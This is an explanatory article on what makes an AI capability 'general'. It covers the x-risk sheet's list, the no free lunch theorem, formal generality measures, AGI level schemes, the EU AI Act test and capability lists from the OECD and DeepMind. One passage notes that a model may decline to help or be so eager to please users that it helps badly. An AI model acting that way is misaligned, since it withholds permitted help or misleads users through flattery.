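# General capabilities in AI models: what makes a capability general, and what six of them indicate

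## Where the list of general capabilities comes from

In AI safety research, a general capability is an ability whose improvement shows in a model's performance on many unrelated tasks. Reasoning is a common example, because a model that reasons better should get better results in mathematics, law and programming. The term is useful to safety researchers, who want to know when a method that makes a model safer also makes it more capable in general. For that purpose, *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) lists nineteen such capabilities in a questionnaire for people writing safety papers.

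### Models, benchmarks and agents

Most of the evidence on general capabilities concerns language models. A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers (its weights) rather than on rules a programmer wrote. Developers first train the network to predict text. It receives a passage and assigns probabilities to what might come next, and the training procedure then adjusts the weights to raise the probability the network gives to the actual continuation. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), to which more than a hundred experts contributed, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

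The result is a base model. It can continue almost any text, but it is an unreliable assistant because it may follow a question with another question, as if continuing a list of exam questions. Developers therefore train it further, on examples of good answers or by rewarding answers that people prefer or that a program can verify.

They can also run the model in a loop, where it uses a tool such as a web browser, receives the result and chooses its next action. A model run this way is an agent. The harness is the software that supplies the agent's tools, memory and prompts. Bengio and colleagues call it "scaffolding".

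Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark score can mislead because the model's training data may have included the questions, a problem called contamination. Bengio and colleagues also describe a wider "evaluation gap", in which systems often do well in controlled tests but worse in real work. Ideally, a benchmark score would be an indicator, a measurement that predicts results on tasks outside the benchmark.

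"General-purpose AI" means a whole model or system that can perform many kinds of task, while a general capability is a single ability that contributes to many kinds of task. A general-purpose model could in principle have a hundred narrow skills and no general capabilities.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

A capability is what a model can do when its users set it up and prompt it to do its best. Researchers contrast this with a propensity, which is what the model tends to do. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) distinguishes the two in nearly those words. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) also distinguishes competence, which is having a capability, from performance, which is displaying it successfully. A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability, or only that the testers failed to draw it out.

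Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give the contrast a mathematical form. For a capability they use a standard model from the theory of educational testing:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the capability of the system, b is the difficulty of the task, and a sets how sharply the chance of success rises as θ passes b. A system whose capability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. With a = 1, a system whose capability is two units above the difficulty succeeds about 88% of the time. Raising θ never lowers the chance of success.

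Propensities differ from capabilities because a system can have too much of a propensity as well as too little. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The average payoffs are $10, $15 and $5, so the middle option is best. A very cautious system takes the $10 and a reckless one goes for the $500, so both choose wrongly even if they can do the arithmetic. The paper therefore replaces the single difficulty b with a lower and an upper limit. The chance of success is highest midway between the limits, falls to roughly one half at either limit, and keeps falling outside them. As the upper limit goes to infinity, the formula becomes the one for capabilities.

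The width of the band depends on the task. Suppose a system likes red and must pick whichever of two pots holds more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue pot holds $101, a slight preference for red is enough to make the system choose wrongly. If the blue pot holds $200 instead, the system can like red much more and still choose correctly.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues pushed models from six families towards either extreme of four propensities, including risk aversion. They used easy questions so that lack of ability would not limit the models' performance. Propensities estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on held-out tasks, and capability and propensity together predicted success better than either did alone. This complicates the use of benchmark scores as indicators, because an ordinary score mixes ability with propensity, and two models with the same score may differ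 in both.

### The x-risk sheet

"X-risk" is short for existential risk, a risk that could permanently curtail humanity's long-term potential. The x-risk sheet is an appendix to the 2022 paper and has fifteen questions, some answered in prose and some by ticking a box. Eight concern how a piece of research might make future AI systems safer, six concern the balance between safety and general capabilities, and the last leaves room for clarifications.

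Question 12 contains the list. Hendrycks and Mazeika ask authors there whether their work improves, or helps research towards, any of the following:

- prediction in general, classification, and estimating the state of a system;
- generating content and compressing data;
- carrying out clear instructions, being helpful and being informative;
- reasoning, planning, doing research, optimising, and making decisions in sequence;
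- learning from labelled data, or from raw data that supply their own answers;
- efficiency and scalability;
- recursive self-improvement, open-ended goals, and access to the internet.

The list is open, since the question ends with "or similar capabilities". It includes data compression, reasoning, planning and recursive self-improvement, all terms that researchers still use. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then do the same. Researchers now call "executing clear instructions" instruction following, and "models accessing the Internet" is internet use.

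The list is an odd mixture, which the heading of question 12, "General Goals", helps to explain. The entries are things researchers pursue, and not all of them are abilities of a model. Self-supervised learning is a way of training. Efficiency and scalability are properties of methods and machines as much as of models. Helpfulness is at least partly a propensity, since a model may be able to help but decline, or be so inclined to please users that it helps badly. A harness provides internet access, and the model's capability lies in using it. Anyone who wants to measure an entry must first decide what property its score should measure.

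By general capabilities, Hendrycks and Mazeika mean such things as accuracy on "typical" tasks, reasoning on typical problems and sequential decisions in typical environments. They include the word "typical" because of the no free lunch theorem, a mathematical result that no learning method beats another on average over every task that one could define. They leave the reader to judge what makes a task typical.

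The same circle of researchers also defines general capabilities as the nineteen on the list and others like them. The definition excludes specialised capabilities that serve one downstream application, with climate modelling as the example. That case is clear enough, but programming is harder to classify because it is both an application and a means of doing many other things.

A tick in box 12 weakens the case that a paper improves safety more than it improves general capabilities, but according to the sheet, no single answer decides the matter. The example sheets that Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in show how much is left to discretion. One covers a set of text adventure games that they built with several colleagues to test whether artificial agents behave morally. To finish the experiments in reasonable time, the team modified a widely used software library so that a language model generated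 text faster. Hendrycks and Mazeika acknowledge on the sheet that this contributes to general capabilities research, and both efficiency and generation are on the list. They still leave the box empty, on the grounds that the change was a minor part of the work and that other tools already gave similar speed-ups.

Another example is anomaly detection, the recognition of inputs unlike those a model was trained on. Better anomaly detectors might improve general capabilities by helping a model choose which data to learn from next. Hendrycks and Mazeika leave that box empty too, because there had been little crossover between the two fields. Both decisions are reasonable, but they rest on Hendrycks and Mazeika's estimates of how large an effect is rather than on measurements.

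### The human comparison in question 13

In question 13, Hendrycks and Mazeika ask whether the skill under study is one that general cognitive ability or educational attainment is known to predict strongly. General cognitive ability here means the ability to solve arbitrary abstract problems that require no expertise, and educational attainment means the highest level of schooling a person has completed. The reasoning is that humans are the general intelligences we already have, so if cleverer or better-educated people tend to be better at something, a machine that gets better at it may be getting cleverer in general. Elsewhere in the paper, they expect no such link for qualities such as honesty and kindness, since an agent can be knowledgeable and quick-witted without having them.

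They call this "some evidence", which seems right. It comes from how abilities go together in people, who have similar brains and broadly similar schooling. Language models acquire their abilities differently, and can have combinations of abilities that would be very strange in a person. Bengio and colleagues call the performance of leading systems "jagged". The systems they reviewed, up to the end of 2025, could answer graduate-level science questions but still had trouble counting the objects in a picture, which a psychologist who knew only human test results would not have predicted. Question 13 can help researchers decide where to look for a general capability in machines, but it can't establish that one is there.

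### Three questions to put to a capability

Neither the questionnaire nor the definition built on it includes an argument that each entry has predictive power. Hendrycks and Mazeika explain why they ask question 12, but they don't show that a model that plans better will also classify better, or that one that compresses better will also reason better. The only plot of experimental data in their paper covers one entry, classification. It shows that models that are more accurate on ImageNet, a large benchmark of labelled photographs, also tend to be better at detecting anomalies. When they advise researchers to check whether a safety method affects general capabilities, they suggest measuring "correlates" such as ImageNet accuracy or the reward a system earns in Atari games, and they assume that these are correlates.

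This is reasonable for a checklist, since a paper's author can tick an entry with little effort and explain it in the space at the end of the sheet. Using an entry as an indicator of how well a model does across tasks requires more evidence, which has to come from experiments on models.

Such evidence can answer three separate questions. Suppose, for example, that teachers at a school give every pupil a vocabulary test in September and compare the results with the pupils' marks in physics and history the following June.

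One question is whether the score predicts scores on other tests. The teachers find that pupils who know more words also get better marks in both subjects. Researchers check this for AI models by giving many models the test along with unrelated tests and seeing whether the models rank in a similar order. Question 13 is a version of this question put to humans. If the score does predict other scores, it is useful for forecasting, but this doesn't show why the scores are related. The pupils with large vocabularies may be the ones who read a lot, and the models with high scores may be the ones with more training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train them.

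Does training the capability raise scores on other kinds of task? Suppose the teachers act on their finding and make everybody learn word lists for a year. Vocabulary scores rise, but physics marks stay the same. Researchers would say there was no transfer, which is an improvement on one kind of task that results from training on another. To test for transfer, they train one copy of a model on the ability, leave a second copy alone, and compare the two on other kinds of task. This question is the closest to the purpose of the x-risk sheet, because a safety method that improves a capability without transfer makes the model better only at that capability.

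Can a system have the capability and lack the others? A pupil who loves crosswords might have the largest vocabulary in the school and still fail physics. One such case is enough to show that a large vocabulary does not bring the other abilities with it. The September finding can still hold, since the vocabulary test may forecast the marks of nearly everyone else, but the forecast depends on who is sitting the test. If next year's intake were all crossword enthusiasts, the teachers would have to check it again. Researchers likewise have to recheck a benchmark that ranked one generation of language models well before relying on it for a system built in a different way.

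## What makes a capability general

A capability can be general only over some chosen range of tasks. This follows from the no free lunch theorem, which is the reason Hendrycks and Mazeika use the word "typical". David Wolpert proved the theorem for learning from examples in 1996, and he and William Macready proved a version for search and optimisation in 1997. Definitions of generality differ mainly in which tasks they cover and how much weight they give each one.

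### The no free lunch theorem

To illustrate the argument, suppose a program has to answer yes or no about two items it has never seen, and the four possible answer keys (yes-yes, yes-no, no-yes and no-no) are equally likely. A program that answers yes twice gets two right under yes-yes, one under each of the mixed keys and none under no-no, for an average of one. A program that answers yes and then no gets one, two, none and one under the same four keys, in order, which also averages one. The other two ways of answering give the same average.

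Examples don't help a program predict unseen answers if all answer keys are equally likely at the start. With three yes/no items, there are eight possible keys. If the program sees that one answer is yes, four keys remain and are still equally likely, so copying the known answer works no better than reversing it. With k possible answers and n items, there are kⁿ keys. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) explains that seeing m of the items leaves kⁿ⁻ᵐ keys, all still equally likely. Averaged over every yes/no problem, any learner gets 50% of the unseen items right.

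The result depends on all eight keys being equally likely. Suppose instead that in nine problems out of ten all three items have the same answer, and in the tenth the key is picked at random from the eight. The program that copies the known answer now gets 1.9 of the two unseen items right on average, and the one that reverses it gets 0.1. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, point out that the equal-likelihood assumption is strange, since it makes a green sky tomorrow just as likely as a blue one even after a thousand years of blue skies. They object to the common use of the theorem as proof that no general-purpose algorithm exists.

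The No Free Lunch theorem can still be relevant in practice. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, shows that a method's expected performance is the sum of its performance on each possible problem, weighted by that problem's probability. A method therefore does well when it suits the problems that are likely to come up. But a researcher who knows only that some problems are likelier than others still can't tell which method suits the likely ones.

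Wolpert's example is cross-validation, the standard practice of holding back some data, trying several methods on it and keeping the one that does best. A scientist who always kept the worst method would do equally well, averaged over all possible problems. According to Wolpert, nobody has formalised the assumption that makes this a mistake. The same assumption justifies contests with hidden test questions, so anyone who uses a benchmark score as an indicator relies on it too.

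Researchers have proposed several exact definitions that make the choice of tasks explicit. Most describe how general a whole system is, but researchers can also apply them to a single capability by checking whether the system's results rise across the chosen range of tasks when that capability improves.

### Every computable environment

The widest range in use comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. They begin with an informal idea, that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turn it into a formula:

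Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

- π is the agent, meaning any rule that takes the history of what has happened so far and chooses the next action.
- μ is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.
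- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen reference computer.

The factor 2^(−K(μ)) halves an environment's weight for every extra bit in its description, so an environment that needs ten more bits counts for about a thousandth as much. Legg and Hutter justify this weighting by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Some critics had argued that the no free lunch theorem makes universal intelligence impossible. Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem assumes all environments have equal weight, which is not the case in their formula.

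They rank some simple agents to show how the measure behaves. An agent that acts at random scores low. One that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after each observation scores higher, but it fails a game that rewards only alternating between "up" and "down", because it doesn't consider its own last action. An agent with a longer memory can play that game, and one that also looks two steps ahead will give up a small reward now for a larger one later. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scores below even the agent that keeps a table. It would get a very high reward at chess, but chess carries little weight in the measure and Deep Blue can do nothing else.

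The measure's greatest weakness is its dependence on the choice of reference computer. Changing the computer alters every K by at most a fixed number of bits, but K is an exponent in the weights, so a difference of 20 bits can change a weight about a millionfold. Legg and Hutter acknowledged the problem and suggested allowing only simple reference computers. They expected the choice among these to matter little for highly intelligent machines.

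Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, later showed that without such a restriction, the choice of reference computer can drastically change an agent's score. They constructed a reference computer that gives great weight to an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows one particular policy, but gives no reward ever again once the agent departs from it. By varying this construction, they could bring any computable policy arbitrarily close to the top score, and bring AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest score under the original measure, arbitrarily close to the bottom. They concluded that the score is "entirely subjective". Legg and Hutter's restriction might exclude such contrived computers, but nobody had found a principled way to pick the right one.

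The weighting has its own critics. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the emphasis on a wide range of environments but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for the weights. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that the score depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, although almost all environments are more complex than that. K is also uncomputable, so any practical test has to approximate the formula, as Legg and Veness attempted in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011).

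### Efficiency at learning

Legg and Hutter judge an agent by the reward it earns, regardless of how it earns it. They accept that a gigantic look-up table with a prepared response for every situation would be as intelligent as an ingenious algorithm that achieved the same results. Chollet (2019) rejects this in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, because a developer with unlimited data, or unlimited freedom to build in the answers, can make a system that is highly skilled at any number of tasks but still can't cope with anything new.

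Chollet therefore defines a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". This efficiency is relative to the system's priors (the knowledge built into it), its experience (the practice or data it has had) and the generalisation difficulty of the tasks (roughly, how far they go beyond that experience). If two systems start with the same knowledge and have the same practice, the more intelligent one gains more skill. The look-up table is skilled but not intelligent under this definition, because its builder supplied all the answers.

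Chollet's definition makes the range of tasks explicit. For general AI, he chooses the range of tasks humans can do, and he wants tests to assume roughly the knowledge that people start with. He based his benchmark, the ARC-AGI puzzles, on this approach.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, questions whether a concept as broad as intelligence can be reduced to efficient learning, although it grants that efficient learning is one manifestation of it. An elderly surgeon, for example, may learn new techniques slowly and still be the best person in the hospital to perform an operation. Chollet can answer that the surgeon's skill is the product of intelligence exercised over many years, and that a test should measure skill and intelligence separately.

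For safety research, a model's skill often matters more than how efficiently it learned that skill. A model that can help someone attack a computer network is dangerous even if it needed a wasteful amount of training data to learn how. Learning efficiency matters for predicting what a system will do with tasks its developers never anticipated.

### How evenly a system copes

A system's average score reveals little about how general it is. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) compares two agents, A and B, that each get 62.5% of the questions right on six tasks of four questions each. B looks more general when the questions are sorted by difficulty, because it is reliable on easy questions and its success rate drops sharply on hard ones. A is inconsistent at every level of difficulty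 and gets every question in one subject area wrong. Grouping the questions by task instead makes A look more general, since it gets something right on every task while B fails two tasks completely.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues therefore plot an agent's success rate, ψ(h), against the difficulty of the tasks, h. They define the agent's capability as the area under the curve:

Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh, from h = 0 to infinity

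Generality depends on the shape of the curve. It is highest when the agent solves everything up to some difficulty and nothing beyond it, which makes the curve a single step, and it falls as successes and failures scatter over a wider range of difficulties. An assistant that does all simple things but nothing harder has high generality and low capability. On 25 puzzles about continuing a series of letters, a computer program had higher capability than a human participant but lower generality. On another test, made up of 140 small learning experiments, simple learning programs were more general than people of similar capability.

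This approach avoids having to choose weights, but it requires deciding which tasks are difficult. Consider­ing human success rates as the measure of difficulty, a model with the "jagged" abilities that Bengio and colleagues describe, which has trouble counting the objects in a picture, has a ragged curve and low generality. The same model may look quite even if difficulty is based on the success rates of other AI models. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues prefer to derive difficulty from the resources a task requires, such as working memory, so that it doesn't depend on a particular population. For many real tasks, though, those resources aren't obvious.

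### Percentiles and breadth

*Levels of AGI* (artificial general intelligence), a 2023 paper by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, also separates breadth from level, but it measures level against people. Its performance scale runs from level 0 (no AI) through Emerging, Competent, Expert and Virtuoso to Superhuman. According to the summary in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025), a Competent general system performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, an Expert system at the 90th, and a Virtuoso system at the 99th, while a Superhuman system outperforms everyone.

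The grid's other axis is generality, and *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes the definition of this term as "the range of tasks for which an AI system reaches a target performance threshold". The axis has two columns, one for narrow systems, which handle a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, and one for general systems, which handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Google DeepMind has used the grid in its safety planning. The plan in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) is aimed at general systems that match the 99th percentile of skilled adults.

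Two columns are too few for a system that does twenty kinds of office work, which is neither as narrow as a chess program nor able to do most of what people do. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel replace the columns with five degrees of generality. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) keeps the grid but adds a "Broad" column in the middle. These revisions suggest that the basic idea still works with more columns, but they don't settle how to count tasks. For example, writing an email and writing a report could be one task or two.

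*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) praises the framework for making generality explicit, but finds that it also needs to specify more fully how human percentiles translate into levels. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on the grid, says that existing benchmarks miss parts of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with human performance. It therefore lists the cognitive abilities an AGI should have, which is another way to choose the range.

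### The legal test in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act places certain legal duties on developers of general-purpose AI models, which it defines as models that display "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different products. The definition contains no number, but a recital, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, suggests that a model should qualify if it has at least a billion adjustable parameters and was trained on a large amount of data by predicting parts of that data.

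In July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines with a more practical test. A model is presumed to be general-purpose if its developer used more than 10²³ arithmetic operations to train it and it can either produce language (as text or speech) or turn text into images or video. The test is only indicative, so a model's actual range of tasks can override it. One example in the guidelines is a model trained only to transcribe speech, which may pass both parts of the test but does too few things to count as general-purpose.

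Regulators need a rule that a company can apply before testing its model on thousands of tasks, and developers generally know how much computation they used in training. But computation predicts breadth only among models that learn from broad data. The requirement about language, images and video helps identify those models. The threshold will also become less reliable if better training methods let developers build equally broad models with less computation.

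### A calculator, a chess engine, a protein model and an uneven model

A pocket calculator is better than any human at long division. It could be perfectly general on Hernández-Orallo and colleagues' measure if the tasks were limited to arithmetic and difficulty were measured by the number of digits, because it would answer every problem correctly until the numbers were too long for it. It can do almost nothing in a wider range of tasks. It also doesn't learn, so it has no intelligence by Chollet's definition, and Morris and colleagues don't classify calculator software as AI.

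Chess engines are harder to classify because "the system" can mean either the finished engine or the procedure that produced it. A finished engine is narrow because it plays one game. Legg and Hutter observe that Garry Kasparov, the world champion whom Deep Blue beat, would remain a formidable player if someone changed the rules, while Deep Blue would need reprogramming. But DeepMind's AlphaZero used a single learning procedure to master chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, so that procedure is somewhat general over board games. Chollet's definition applies most naturally to the procedure, which would score lower under it for needing millions of practice games.

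Google DeepMind's AlphaFold model predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence. Shah and colleagues credit it with an understanding of proteins far beyond any human's, and Morris and colleagues classify it as superhuman but narrow. Biologists use its predictions in drug design, the study of disease and many other areas, so improving AlphaFold has wide effects. But these effects all come from one kind of prediction, and improving it does not help AlphaFold write a contract or find a bug in a program. AlphaFold therefore has a specialised capability with many applications. It falls outside the Commission's test because it produces structures instead of language, images or video.

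The most important case for language models is a system that is strong on average but fails at simple things. An average score can hide these failures. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues' measure reveals them, provided its difficulty scale rates the failed tasks as easy. Morris and colleagues' levels are less decisive, because a system can reach the required percentile on "most" tasks and still fail embarrassingly on others. Legg and Hutter's formula gives simple environments the most weight, but an environment is simple in their sense if a short program can describe it. A photograph of a kitchen table needs a very long program, so a model could do well in the formula's simplest environments and still be unable to count the cups on the table.

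### Does general intelligence exist?

In December 2025 Yann LeCun, a neural network pioneer and Meta's longtime chief AI scientist, said in an interview that general intelligence does not exist. He argued that human intelligence is highly specialised, and that people think of themselves as general only because they can imagine only the problems they are equipped to think about. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that, because of the no free lunch theorem, any finite system must specialise to some degree. But he claimed that brains and large AI models approximate Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer, and so could in principle learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data.

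LeCun answered with a calculation that treats the million or so fibres of the optic nerve as yes/no signals. Each way of assigning a yes or a no to every possible pattern of signals is a possible visual task, and there are 2^(2^1,000,000) of them. A brain with 10¹⁴ connections, each described by 32 bits, has at most 2^(3.2 × 10¹⁵) possible configurations, so it can carry out only a vanishingly small fraction of those tasks.

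The arithmetic is right, but it proves little against Hassabis, who had already given up the claim that a finite system could do everything. Almost all of those tasks assign yes and no without any pattern, and nobody would want a machine to perform them. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) answers the no free lunch argument in a similar way. If the theorem's assumptions described our world, general learning would be futile, but experience shows that it isn't.

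Hassabis's argument also has a gap, because a system that could learn something with unlimited time and data may not be able to do it now, or ever. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues distinguish potential generality, the capacity to learn many things, from actual generality, which is success at many things. Hassabis was defending potential generality, whereas LeCun was counting the tasks a real brain can perform. LeCun said the disagreement was largely about vocabulary, and he seems to be right about that.

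*On the Measure of a Model: From Intelligence to Generality* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) proposes dropping the concept of intelligence from AI evaluation. It identifies three assumptions behind intelligence tests for language models: generality, that a system should do well on many tasks; stability, that some fixed set of tasks will remain representative; and realism, that one real underlying capacity produces the results. The paper keeps only generality.

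Dhar and colleagues illustrate this with three engineers who design robots to play handball, badminton and polo. The first trains a robot for all three games and succeeds. The second decides in advance that only handball and badminton matter, and ends up with a robot that can't play polo. The third looks for a single quantity of "athletic intelligence" that determines performance at everything, and fails because the games make incompatible demands. The story shows that one can aim for generality without believing in a hidden capacity, but it doesn't show that the capacity is absent, because Dhar and colleagues decided how each robot would turn out.

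They also consider the objection that intelligence must be real because people who are good at one task are often good at others. They reply that the tasks may simply overlap in what they require, in which case a common capacity adds nothing to the explanation. The correlation is enough for forecasting, but its cause matters to someone deciding what to train. If scores rise together because of one underlying ability, improving it should improve all of them. If different tasks share different components, training one component may help with only some of the tasks.

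The mathematics in the paper is less convincing than its general proposal. Dhar and colleagues define generality as average performance across tasks, then argue that an average cannot distinguish a model that fails the easy tasks from one that fails the hard ones. To repair this they adopt Hernández-Orallo and colleagues' idea that generality is 1/S, where S is the spread of a model's success over difficulty, and write the spread as:

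S² = ∫ (h − h̄)² ψ(h) dh

Here h̄ is the average difficulty, weighted by the model's success rate. S is 1.5 for a model that solves everything up to difficulty 3 and nothing harder, and about 4.2 for one whose cutoff is 6. By this formula, the second model is much less general, although Hernández-Orallo and colleagues assign maximum generality to a perfect step curve, which both models have.

Dhar and colleagues also claim that when a model is tested on n tasks with m examples each, the error in its estimated average shrinks in proportion to 1/√(nm). Their proof contains a more cautious result, in which one part of the error shrinks as the examples per task increase and another shrinks only as the number of tasks increases. The cautious result is more credible, because a benchmark with a million questions on ten tasks still samples only ten tasks.

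## Other lists of general abilities

Psychologists listed general abilities long before AI researchers did. One of the best-known lists comes from *Mainstream Science on Intelligence*, a statement on human intelligence that the psychologist Linda Gottfredson wrote in 1994, after *The Bell Curve* had started a public argument about IQ. The statement, published in the Wall Street Journal, set out 25 conclusions that she considered mainstream among researchers. She asked 131 researchers to sign it, of whom 52 agreed, 48 refused and 31 didn't reply. According to Gottfredson, 7 of those who refused thought the statement didn't represent the mainstream, 11 didn't know whether it did, and 30 had other reasons.

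*Mainstream Science on Intelligence* describes intelligence in its first conclusion as "a very general mental capability" that includes reasoning, planning, problem solving, abstract thought, understanding complex ideas, and learning quickly and from experience. Gottfredson presents these as examples of what a single capability lets people do, whereas the x-risk sheet lists its entries in separate boxes. In *The General Intelligence Factor*, Gottfredson (1998) wrote that most experts used g as their working definition of intelligence. Psychologists find this general factor when they analyse people's scores on many mental tests, and she credited it with most of the differences between people on such tests.

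The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll, puts more emphasis on separate abilities. It arranges abilities in three levels. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) summarises a version with g at the top, 16 broad abilities in the middle and more than 80 narrow ones at the bottom. The broad abilities include fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems), short-term memory, processing speed and visual processing, as well as smell, touch and movement. Induction (finding the rule behind a set of examples) is a narrow ability related to fluid reasoning. Planning is not one of the 16 broad abilities.

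### A percentage score for AGI

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) applies this theory to machines. Hendrycks and his co-author Mantas Mazeika had also written the x-risk sheet. The paper defines AGI as an AI with mental abilities at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult, and divides these abilities into ten domains: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing, and speed. The domains follow the human theory closely. The main changes are that the paper leaves out physical abilities such as touch and movement, combines two kinds of knowledge, and splits long-term memory in two.

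Each domain is worth 10 points out of 100. Within a domain, each ability is worth a few points, which a system usually earns by reaching a threshold. For example, a system earns both points for arithmetic if it correctly answers more than 95% of a set of school-level word problems and has not simply memorised them. The four points for induction depend on Raven's matrices, puzzles in which the test-taker works out the missing piece of a pattern. A system does the puzzles once in words and once in pictures. Each time, it earns one point for reaching the human median and a second for reaching the 90th percentile. A system earns the single point for planning by scoring at least 90% on each of two planning benchmarks.

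OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, scores 27%, and its GPT-5, released in 2025, scores 57%. GPT-5 gets full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing. For reasoning, it gets 7 out of 10 and GPT-4 gets 0. Neither model gets any points for storing long-term memories. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website still listed scores for only these two models, so their latest published figure is more than a year behind the newest systems.

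Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, considers the ten domains a major improvement on single benchmarks but objects that equal weights turn intelligence into a "flat checklist". A system that scores 90% on speed and zero on storing memories still gets nine points from the two. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) similarly objects that averaging can let an exceptional result in one domain hide the complete absence of another. Hendrycks and colleagues accept the point, warning that a system could score 90% overall and still have a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing all ten domain scores alongside the total.

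*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* credits the definition with fixing its domains in advance, so that nobody can declare success by picking the domains where a system happens to do well. It also criticises the definition for not specifying whether performing well when prompted is enough. This matters because a system might be able to do everything on the list but do very little of it unasked.

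Hendrycks and colleagues give every domain the same weight, so reasoning counts no more than hearing. They explain that on-the-spot reasoning strongly predicts how well people do on other mental tests, but does not necessarily do so for AI systems. This is more cautious than the x-risk sheet, in which Hendrycks and Mazeika counted human correlations as "some evidence" about machines. The caution seems justified, but it also applies to the ten domains. Psychologists grouped tests into broad abilities largely because the same people tend to do well on them. If human correlations can't show which ability predicts the others in a machine, the same is true of which tests belong together. The domains are easier to defend as a way of comparing an AI with a human adult, which is what the definition requires.

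### The OECD and Google DeepMind

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that advises its mostly wealthy member countries on policy, made a list for governments. It published *Introducing the OECD AI Capability Indicators* in 2025, after five years of work. The nine indicators are language; social interaction; problem solving; creativity; metacognition (thinking about one's own thinking) and critical thinking; knowledge, learning and memory; vision; manipulation; and robotic intelligence. Each has a five-level scale, with the abilities that are hardest for AI at the top. According to the OECD, a level describes what systems at that level can do accurately and consistently, so an occasional success is not enough.

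The OECD modelled the indicators on human abilities partly because these change little over time. A scale based on them should remain usable as AI improves, at least until AI surpasses the full range of human performance. *The OECD AI exposure measure* later compared the abilities of current AI with the requirements of different occupations, and counted an occupation as more exposed when the gap was smaller. Measuring how AI might affect plumbers, for example, requires covering work done by hand, which helps explain why the OECD's list includes manipulation and robotics when Hendrycks and colleagues leave them out.

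*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, from Google DeepMind in March 2026, lists ten "cognitive faculties". Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, and executive functions, which direct behaviour towards goals and include planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, are combinations of the basic ones. Problem solving, for example, relies heavily on reasoning and planning.

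The DeepMind team proposes measuring the faculties by giving an AI system and a large sample of people the same tasks under the same conditions. The sample should be representative of adults with at least an upper secondary education. The result is a profile showing what percentage of the sample the system outperforms on each faculty. So far the team has published profiles only for hypothetical systems, and it says good tests are scarce for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition.

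The team also acknowledges that researchers still have to show how each faculty relates to real-world performance. For instance, it expects a system that can't plan to struggle with long tasks, but it bases this on theory.

### Which abilities recur

The table compares the lists on six entries from the x-risk sheet. For the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, it covers the 16 broad abilities, and for the OECD, the names of the nine indicators.

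| List | Reasoning | Planning | Instruction following | Data compression | Recursive self-improvement | Internet use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-risk sheet | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *Mainstream Science on Intelligence* | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Yes | Yes, within reasoning | No | No | No | No |
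| OECD | Not by name | Not by name | No | No | No | No |
| *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* | Yes | Yes, within executive functions | No | No | No | No, but tool use is included |

Reasoning appears on every list except the OECD's, where the closest indicator is problem solving. Planning appears on most lists but ranks lower. *A Definition of AGI* gives it one point out of a hundred, and DeepMind's framework lists it as one of several executive functions.

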